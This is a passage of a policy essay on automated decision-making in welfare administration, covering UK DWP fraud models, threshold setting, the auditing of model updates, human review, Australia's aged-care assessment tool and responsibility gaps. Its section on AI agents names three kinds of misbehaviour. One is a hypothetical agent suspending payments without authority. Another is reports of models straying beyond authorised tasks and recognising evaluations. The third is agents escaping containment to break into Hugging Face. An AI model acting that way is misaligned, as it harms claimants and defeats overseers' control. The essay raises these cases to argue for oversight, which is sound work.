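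Checking a random sample every year would help to answer that. The DWP does this with advances, mixing randomly chosen requests with the high-risk ones that it sends to staff. It reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common fraud is. In the invented office, where 2% of claims are wrong, a system three times as effective as random selection would be right about only 6% of the claims it flags.

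The DWP assessment for the year to March 2025 also found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff refused the referred requests at an equivalent rate. Even when refusal rates are equal, one group can face more checks that end in approval. Suppose a model refers 2% of one group and 1% of another, and staff refuse 30% of the referrals in each. A referral is equally reliable for both groups, which is one common standard of fairness, but 1.4% of the first group are checked and then approved, compared with 0.7% of the second. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the concerns about nationality and closed the matter without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

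The model referred older claimants more often and was less often right about them. The department concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it, but kept using it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the people the model had flagged had answered the optional equality questions. It therefore has no such figures for race or sex.

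### Who sets the threshold

Once the benefits office stops assuming its system catches every wrong claim, it has to choose between missing more wrong claims and flagging more people who are entitled to their money. Suppose it can set the threshold for flagging a claim at either of two levels.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught, out of 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,000 (50%) |
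| Wrong claims missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Rightful claimants flagged, out of 98,000 | 4,900 (5%) | 980 (1%) |
| Total flags | 6,500 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24.6% | 50.5% |

The lower threshold catches 600 more wrong claims than the higher one, but it also flags 3,920 more rightful claimants, or about 6.5 for each extra wrong claim. Only 13% of the additional flags are correct. This is hard to see from the average of 24.6%, which includes the easier cases that the higher threshold would have caught anyway.

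A statistician can calculate that ratio but cannot say whether it is acceptable. That depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. If an official spends an hour on each file, the lower threshold adds 4,520 hours of work, enough for about three full-time staff, and most of the rightful claimants may never notice. If payments stop immediately, 3,920 more households lose money they are owed.

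The DWP uses another model to pick out urgent messages among those Universal Credit claimants send through their online journals. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the model caught 79.7% of the urgent messages in 2024, and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. That second figure is lower than at either threshold in the table, but the choice seems reasonable because a false flag takes staff some time to read, while a missed message might leave someone in a crisis without an answer. The same figures would be very hard to defend in a system that stopped benefits.

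Setting the threshold is therefore a policy decision about how many rightful claimants the office may burden to stop one wrong payment. An official who can be questioned about the decision should make it and sign a record of it. The record should give the options she considered, the errors she expected for each group, what happens to people after they are flagged, and her reasons. Caputo argues that when a system's behaviour depends on which error rates to tolerate, the agency should be required to describe how it settled them. Without such a record, officials can engage in what he calls "value laundering", passing off a contestable political choice as a technical result.

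A supplier may deliver the system with a threshold already set, perhaps the one that looked best in a sales demonstration. If the office accepts it without review, nobody in the office can explain to a parliamentary committee why it was acceptable to wrongly flag 4,900 people when another threshold would have wrongly flagged 980. In a system built on a large language model, written instructions can have the same effect as a threshold. An instruction to treat missing documents as a sign of ineligibility could change thousands of outcomes, and if the supplier keeps the wording confidential, the office does not know what rule it is applying.

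The contract should let the office read and change these settings, but the office may have little bargaining power. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. Building a system in-house avoids that dependence but doesn't solve the other problems. The DWP's record lists no third party in the advances model, and the department still had to explain why the model worked poorly for older claimants.

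### The UK test on Universal Credit reviews

In November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model on a larger task, choosing which Universal Credit claims staff should review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, and researchers warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether a claim is correct. According to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, millions of people will go through one in the coming years.

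The department already uses automation and data matching to select cases for these reviews. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that the department expected about 30% of reviews to find something incorrect. About 70% of the people reviewed would then have correct claims. An AI model should do better than this to be worth using, and the department should check whether it does so for every group it can measure.

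Who a model selects also depends on whether it predicts fraud, any error, or the size of the overpayment. A model that predicts the size of the overpayment might select families with large awards more often, even if their claims were no more likely to be wrong. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* gives a reason to ask for the results early. The campaign group obtained internal documents showing disparities, including by age, in several of the department's pilot models.

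On 9 October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked for figures of this kind. He wanted to know how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion of the referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied on 22 October that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

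The reply may well be accurate. The advances model sends requests to staff who decide whether to pay, and a case review is formally a check on accuracy, so neither necessarily counts as a direct referral for fraud investigation. But MPs learned nothing about the people a model had selected. They might learn more by asking how many people any model had selected for any extra check, and how many of those checks found nothing wrong.

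The record of the advances model is not a strong argument for extending AI to case reviews. The department credits the model as part of a response that more than halved estimated fraud in advances. But its most senior official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Other controls had prevented much more. The department did not say what the model had cost. However, the harm from a wrong referral appears modest, because the department puts the median delay at one day for requests that staff go on to approve. A day's delay can matter to someone who needs an advance to buy food, but it is much less serious than losing a benefit.

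### When an update changes the rule

Suppose the manager of the benefits office chooses the higher threshold and signs the record. Six months later the supplier retrains the model. The threshold stays the same, but the model now scores claimants differently. It still wrongly flags 980 rightful claimants, or 1%, but 588 of them are disabled, up from 490. The false-positive rate has risen from 2.5% to 3% for disabled claimants and fallen from about 0.6% to 0.5% for everyone else. Disabled claimants are now six times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, up from four times, although the overall rate has not changed.

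If nobody told the manager about the update, she could not say whether the system refusing people in July was the one she had approved in January. Leaving a model unchanged is also risky, because conditions change. In Caputo's example, a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may perform poorly on claimants with long COVID.

Outsiders have even more difficulty finding out which version is in use. La Quadrature du Net obtained the French score's source code only for versions the fund used up to 2018, and had to infer from them how later ones might work. The DWP withholds the advances model's version and architecture from its public record under an exemption for preventing crime. It announced the retraining in July 2025, and in April 2026 Trendall reported that details were due in an assessment later that year. In the meantime, a claimant whose advance the department refused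 could not find out whether the old model or a new one had flagged her request.

### Caputo's dossier and the rule for updates

Caputo proposes that US federal agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. For the benefits office, the dossier would start with what the system does, what it leaves to staff, and whether staff use that discretion in practice. It would list the training data's sources and known gaps, error rates for different groups, and the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail. A monitoring plan would set the figures that trigger a review. The dossier would also name the people who may authorise changes, log each change with the reason for it, and state what the supplier refuses to disclose.

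Much of this resembles the impact assessments that some governments already require. The main difference is that the dossier would be part of the official record of a decision, so a claimant's lawyer could challenge the decision by pointing to a missing test or a known fault that the office had ignored. Caputo would ask for much less detail about a system that only sorts the post.

His second proposal deals with updates. An agency could make minor changes by noting them in the log, but a "material" change would require it to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. He suggests four factors for deciding what is material:

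- The update changes outcomes, such as the refusal rate, by more than an amount set in advance.
- Different facts now drive the results, so claimants may need to send different evidence.
- One group fares worse, even if accuracy improves overall.
- The supplier has replaced the type of model, rather than retraining the old one.

The office would miss the update in the example if it looked only at overall outcomes, but the effect on disabled claimants would make the update material. The office would also have to set a figure for how much worse off a group must be before a change counts as material, because almost any retraining will make some group slightly worse off.

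The legal argument for the rule is that an agency that changes who receives a benefit has changed its rule, even if the regulation's text stays the same. Caputo compares it to the American "logical outgrowth" test, under which a final regulation cannot depart so far from the published proposal that the people affected could not have anticipated the change. But he is not entirely clear about how much procedure should follow. He first describes notice and an explanation, which he says would be less onerous than a full public consultation. Elsewhere he argues that a change that materially alters the standard should go through the existing process for amending a rule. For the benefits office, the first procedure could take a few weeks and the second a few years.

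### Whether the added procedure is worth the delay

Caputo himself gives an example of the delay critics fear. US regulators recently took three years to change one number in an air-pollution standard, in a process that involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. If every retraining took anything like that long, public bodies would keep using outdated models. Claimants could suffer too, because the old model would go on flagging disabled people while the benefits office waited to introduce a version that treated them more fairly.

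Caputo replies that an agency can design an audit once and reuse it. The benefits office could run the old and new versions on last year's 100,000 renewals, list every case on which they disagree, and compare the results by group. Most of the work would be in building the test the first time. He also proposes rewarding agencies with what he calls "deference to audit". If an agency has kept its dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had independent auditors verify this, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed.

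Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork. Whether costs will rise this way is still untested. Another risk is that courts might come to accept a complete dossier as proof of a good system, the kind of reliance on procedure that he criticises elsewhere.

The objection about delay seems weak against testing, because an office that cannot compare two versions of its model before switching has no good basis for the switch. It seems stronger against the period of notice, which can hold up an urgent repair. The office could let a change that reduces wrongful flags in every group take effect at once and give notice afterwards, but require notice before a change that flags more people. If the current version is doing serious harm, the office can also stop acting on its flags in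 the meantime. Corrections can be slow even without such a rule, as the DWP's retraining suggests.

### AI agents and the steps nobody chose

A dossier can describe what a risk score does because the score works the same way in every case, but an AI agent chooses some of its steps as it works. Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to resolve each flagged renewal within five days. The agent fetches a claimant's tax records, finds a gap and emails her employer, who does not reply. On the fifth day it suspends her payments, because this closes the case on time. Nobody at the office chose that step, so the office has no answer if she asks who decided to suspend her payments and under what power.

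Rystrøm and colleagues put agents in a separate category because their typology distinguishes systems that have different consequences for values such as accountability. The example shows why they want officials to monitor agents as they work. An official can check a risk score against a file that the office compiled, but the file behind the agent's final letter was compiled by the agent itself. The letter may therefore fit the evidence perfectly even though a fact that would have helped the claimant is missing. The email also caused harm before there was a letter to review, because the claimant's employer now knows that the office is investigating her.

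Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes twenty steps in each case and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of cases will contain at least one wrong step. Over 100,000 renewals, that is roughly 18,000 cases. Many of the errors may be harmless, but an official who reads only the final letters will struggle to identify the harmful ones.

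The usual technical records would fill only some of the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) examines the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. These can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act. They cannot establish who is legally responsible for it, what legal authority it acted under, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. In the example, the log might prove that the agent had access to the payment system, but not that it had the power to suspend a benefit. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person, with software that checks legal limits before every act. Testing the idea in practice is among the paper's open questions.

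Testing an agent before buying it is sensible but may not reveal how it will behave in use. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, partly because the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, good trial results may not predict how it will treat real claimants. This concern applies to agents built on general-purpose models, not to simple risk scores.

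The benefits office can rely less on such tests if it limits what the agent can do. It could let the agent read tax records and draft letters, but set the payment system to reject any suspension that an official has not approved, and require the same approval before the agent contacts an employer. Such barriers can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent with access to benefits records would therefore also need someone monitoring its log in real time, and an official with the authority and means to shut it down.

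## Making human review of individual decisions effective

At the lower of its two thresholds, the benefits office's system flags 6,500 renewals a year, 4,900 of them from people who are entitled to their benefits. This threshold looks more attractive if an official first examines each flag, clears the rightful claimants and stops the rest. At ten minutes a file, the reviews would take about 1,083 hours a year, less than one full-time job. At 40 minutes, they would take about 4,333 hours, or roughly three jobs. The ten-minute review is worthwhile only if officials can find the mistakes in that time and have the power to correct them.

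### When the law treats a human as involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions authorised by a law with safeguards, necessary for a contract, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under guidelines from EU data protection regulators, quoted in the law firm Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), an office cannot avoid the article simply by having an official sign every letter. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

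In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the article to some credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused her one. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German judge who referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The court reasoned that people could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

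After SCHUFA, a benefits office in the EU that stops nearly every payment its supplier's system flags may be making automated decisions, even if an official approves each one. The court did not say how often someone must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. The case also involved a lender using a score calculated by a separate company, so it is an inference, though a fairly natural one, that the ruling applies to a score a public body calculates for itself.

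In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's duties. The current wording of Article 22 applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

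Under Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March. The consultation closed on 29 May, but the ICO's consultation page still refers to a forthcoming final version (ICO, 2026), so the details of the guidance may change.

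*Automated decision-making* (Leiu 2026) sets out the draft's conditions for human review. The reviewer must look at the decision before it takes effect and be able to change it. She must have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and must take the relevant data into account. Every decision must be reviewed this way, so spot checks do not count. The caseworkers who reviewed samples of the output from American eligibility software would not meet this last condition, since nobody looked at the cases outside the sample.

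The British reform also weakens the incentive to involve a person in decisions. As Shoosmiths point out, organisations used to design human review into their systems to avoid a near-ban on solely automated decisions. That near-ban now applies mainly to decisions based on special category data. For most other decisions, organisations need only provide safeguards, such as the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

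Some organisations do not realise that their decisions are automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. This finding concerns recruitment rather than benefits decisions, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

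Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could formally meet every condition even if its reviewers missed most errors.

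### What a reviewer needs

For the benefits office, the legal conditions and the research described below suggest five practical requirements:

- The reviewer can clear a flag herself, and the payment system accepts her decision.
- She has enough time to read the file. The office should find out how long this takes by timing experienced officials on difficult cases, instead of dividing the budget by 6,500.
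- She sees evidence that the system did not use, such as the claimant's letters, or can telephone the claimant. If she has only the tax record behind the score, an error in that record will mislead her too.
- Her training covers how often the system is wrong. At the lower threshold about three flags in four are false, and a reviewer who assumes the opposite will read every file with suspicion.
- She suffers no penalty for disagreeing. If accepting a flag takes one click but clearing it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a reviewer with a daily quota will tend to accept.

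The first requirement is that reviewers have the power to override the system's decision. In 2025, Australia took that power away from the people who assess older citizens for home care.

### How Australia's aged-care assessors lost the override

Since 1 November 2025, assessors have used the Integrated Assessment Tool to assess older Australians seeking government-funded help at home under the Support at Home programme. An assessor questions the older person, by telephone in about a quarter of cases, and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a classification, which sets the level of funding, and another assigns a priority category. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based, so this case does not depend on any feature specific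 to machine learning.

Assessors could override the Integrated Assessment Tool in an early trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. The department then collected 22,002 real assessments in a trial that began in April 2023, and hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. Their report is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. They gave their opinion on the understanding that a human might still make the final decision, and did not examine whether the tool worked well enough to do without one.

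The same documents show that a new edition of the assessment manual, issued for the launch, limited the override to short-term programmes and residential care. Assessors were not to use it to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department described this change as clarifying the rules.

At a Senate hearing, officials also gave a legal reason, saying that the legislation does not permit a delegate to override the classification. When asked who had removed the override, official Greg Pugh did not name anyone and said the decision was "made by government", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The article dates the decision to the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

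Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Another official, Julia Atkinson, replied that a delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person. Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes, which help with the support plan but do not affect the classification. An assessor can therefore spend three hours with someone and record a fact that none of the set questions covers, but that fact will not change the level the algorithm assigns. Under the ICO's draft conditions, the classification would probably count as a solely automated decision, because the delegate can check the inputs but cannot alter the outcome.

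Assessors have described feeling "handcuffed", according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the tool has rated some people as needing less support than they were already receiving. By the time of the hearing, older people had requested about 800 internal reviews. Officials had completed 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. That percentage is a poor estimate of the tool's error rate because people who request a review are not typical and most were still waiting. Also, if reviewers had to use the same algorithm, they could correct only its inputs.

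The department defends abolishing the override as a way to make decisions more consistent. Pugh told the senators that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20–25% of home care packages were approved at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60%. Differences in need might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The department had a real problem, but it could have kept the override and addressed the problem by requiring written reasons for each use and looking into the regions where assessors used it most.

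In June 2026 the government allowed assessors to reopen a finished assessment and correct genuine mistakes. If the new answers produce a different level of funding, the assessor's manager chooses between the two results. Assessors still cannot replace the result itself (HelloCare, 2026). That month the responsible minister, Sam Rae, called the tool a significant improvement (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). But he was not satisfied with how it set priorities and ordered a review of that part within three months. The government also set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*).

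The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Although the investigation provides strong evidence about the missing safeguard, it did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so it gives little indication of how many people received too little care.

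A month later a Senate committee also called for assessors to have the power to override the algorithm. The committee's interim report found that faulty scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospital or residential care too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The independent MP Kate Chaney has introduced a bill that would require human oversight and an override for high-risk automated decisions across the federal government. She objects that the government's fix covers only aged care, and only results that are "clearly incorrect" (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026)).

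In early December 2026, delegates still could not change a classification they believed to be wrong. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The independent review will matter even if Parliament restores the override, because if many of the tool's results are wrong, assessors would have to notice and correct them one at a time. The tool combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes a lack of studies on how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need.

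### How often people notice a machine's mistakes

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people defer to algorithms. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They received a forecast of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the forecast when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the expert.

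The second study also tested for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a forecast of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whether the forecast came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

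These studies do not rule out automation bias. They compared an algorithm with an expert, so participants could have trusted both too much without any difference showing up. Each participant also made a single decision with the contrary evidence in plain view, whereas an official reviewing her fortieth flag of the day has to look for it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. It gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI advice on hiring or lending. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews,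 they said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They were not public officials, but the benefits office would be unwise to rely on its reviewers to correct for a false-positive rate four times as high for disabled claimants.

Language models make the problem harder in one respect, because they give advice in fluent sentences instead of a bare number. Gosciak and colleagues, in *LLMs in Social Services*, asked caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about eligibility for food assistance. Without help, the caseworkers answered 49% correctly. Suggestions from the most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points. But on easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot answered best, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

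The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the child-welfare screening tool to show staff some incorrect scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff knew what the caller had alleged, which was information the tool lacked. This may well explain why they did better than the overseers in the European experiment, though one county's experience cannot prove it.

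### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm because they let a government adopt a faulty or contentious system by promising that an official will have the final say. When the system fails, the blame can fall on that official, who did not choose the system and could not realistically have caught its mistakes.

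Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution rather than letting software decide alone. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this proposal, the benefits office could not cite its reviewers as a reason for choosing the lower threshold without evidence that they can spot false positives.

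In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for human reviewers besides catching errors, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role a human is supposed to play. A claimant may reasonably value a conversation with an official even if the outcome stays the same. That is a good reason to keep the official, though the conversation doesn't make the system safer.

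The Allegheny study challenges Green's argument more directly, since staff in the study caught errors under real conditions. Institutional checks can also fail, as when Sweden's social insurance agency dismissed its inspectorate's warning. In Australia, assessors who knew the older people were among the first to say that the results looked wrong, and an agency without assessors might have taken much longer to find out. But none of this justifies assuming that review works in a particular office, so Green's demand for evidence is still valid, and it is easy to meet.

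### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Many offices would use their override rate, the share of the system's outputs that staff reject, to assess human review. A low rate could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers accept whatever they see. Poland's job centres used to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the profiles were nearly always right.

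An office can interpret an override rate only if it knows how many outputs were wrong. If 5% of the benefits office's flags were false, a 5% override rate could mean that reviewers made no mistakes. At the lower threshold, 75% are false, so overriding 5% of 6,500 flags would clear at most 325 rightful claimants, and at least 4,575 others would lose their payments. A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good, because reviewers who cleared half the flags at random would clear 2,450 rightful claimants along with 800 people who were no longer entitled.

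The office can test its reviewers directly by planting cases whose correct answer it already knows. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Suppose two experienced officials, working separately with full evidence, identify 400 past claimants who were clearly entitled. The office disguises these files, marks each one "stop", and mixes them in with the year's flagged cases. The reviewers know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and the payment system ignores their decisions on the test files.

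Suppose the reviewers clear 240 of the 400, or 60%. If real false positives are about as hard to spot, they will clear 2,940 of the 4,900 rightful claimants, and the other 1,960 will wrongly lose their payments. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 1,700 to 2,200. Even 1,700 is well above the 980 people whom the higher threshold would wrongly flag with no review at all. By lowering its threshold because it had reviewers, the office would have about doubled the number of rightful claimants who lose money.

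The test should also include correct flags, or a reviewer could score perfectly by clearing every case. If reviewers also clear one in ten of the 1,600 wrong claims, the office stops only 1,440 of them. Its override rate would then be 48%, which a parliamentary committee might take for vigorous scrutiny if it did not know about the 1,960.

The office can use the same method to decide how long a review should take. It could give comparable sets of planted files to two groups of reviewers, one with ten minutes per file and the other with 40. If the longer review cleared 85% of the false positives, 735 people would wrongly lose payments instead of 1,960. The extra 3,250 hours would prevent 1,225 of these losses, at about two hours and 40 minutes of staff time each. If the longer review cleared only 62%, the office would do better to spend the money on different evidence or a higher threshold.

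Planted files can only contain errors that somebody has already recognised, and the errors nobody has noticed may be the hardest to spot. The office should therefore also take a random sample of the payments its reviewers stopped and have someone else investigate each case from the beginning, including by talking to the claimant. It should use the results to judge the review process, not to rank individual staff, because a reviewer who fears a bad score for missing false positives can protect herself by clearing every file.

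## Settling who answers for the system's decisions

If the benefits office's reviewers miss 1,960 false flags, that many rightful claimants lose their payments. The reviewers approved stopping the payments, but they did not train the model, choose the threshold or decide that ten minutes a file was enough. The office should settle who will answer for such losses before they happen, though some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for them.

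### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

The best-known version of this doubt comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Machines that learn produce some outputs that nobody, including their makers and operators, could have foreseen or controlled.
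3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those outputs.

Ordinary morality links responsibility to control. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and her radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames her, and society absorbs the loss. Most machines, however, are under someone's control. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she answers for how she uses it, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently.

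Matthias thinks this arrangement fails when a system can learn. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. No operator gave that command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the system had changed its own settings since installation. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of ordinary code, but cannot read what a neural network has learned. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some mistakes to improve. Having an expert check every output would defeat the purpose of a machine like the one Matthias describes for diagnosing lung cancer, which is meant to work where no expert is available.

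The benefits office's model does not learn while in use and changes only when the supplier updates it. Officials still cannot predict which claimants it will wrongly flag, but they can predict how many. Matthias dismisses such figures because a statistic cannot guarantee against a particular error. That seems too hasty for a public body's system. Nobody at the office could have known that this claimant would lose her money in March, but the manager who signed the threshold record expected the system to wrongly flag 980 claimants.

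### Choosing to use the system

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, law and ethics, bases responsibility on foresight. A driver who knows she has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. By the same reasoning, an official who puts a system into use is responsible for the kinds of mistake she knew it might make and those she ought to have known about. A manager who never asked for the false-positive rate could not plead ignorance, because asking was part of her job.

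The chapter concedes that a gap in accountability may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. AI agents seem the most likely source of such cases because they choose their own steps, but even with agents the unforeseeable part may be small. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben concludes that people who say the model "went rogue" are looking for accountability in the wrong place.

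The handbook chapter also argues that even if a gap did exist, it might not matter much. An engineer can repair a system even if nobody deserves punishment, and a community can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral. This argument is less persuasive for a benefits office, where a repair depends on somebody having the duty to make it.

The claimant can take the office to a tribunal, whoever is right about blame. If the tribunal finds that she was entitled to her benefit, the office has to pay it, even if every official acted carefully.

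This legal responsibility has weak points, at least in England and Wales. According to the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), public law developed to hold human officials to account, and basic questions are unresolved, such as whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The Commission, which recommends changes to the law, has taken this on as a project and may propose a general legal framework.

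Compensation is also harder to get than arrears, because it usually requires proof that somebody was careless. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the legal position for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), an employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, but nobody is automatically liable for the AI system's own mistakes, because it is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's final statement also discusses duties that an organisation keeps even when someone else does the work. These could matter to hospitals and schools, which already owe some such duties.

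### Many hands, and blame for the nearest worker

Responsibility is hard to assign in most public bodies because several people are partly responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The handbook chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Someone was clearly responsible for the deaths, but it was hard to work out how much each person had contributed.

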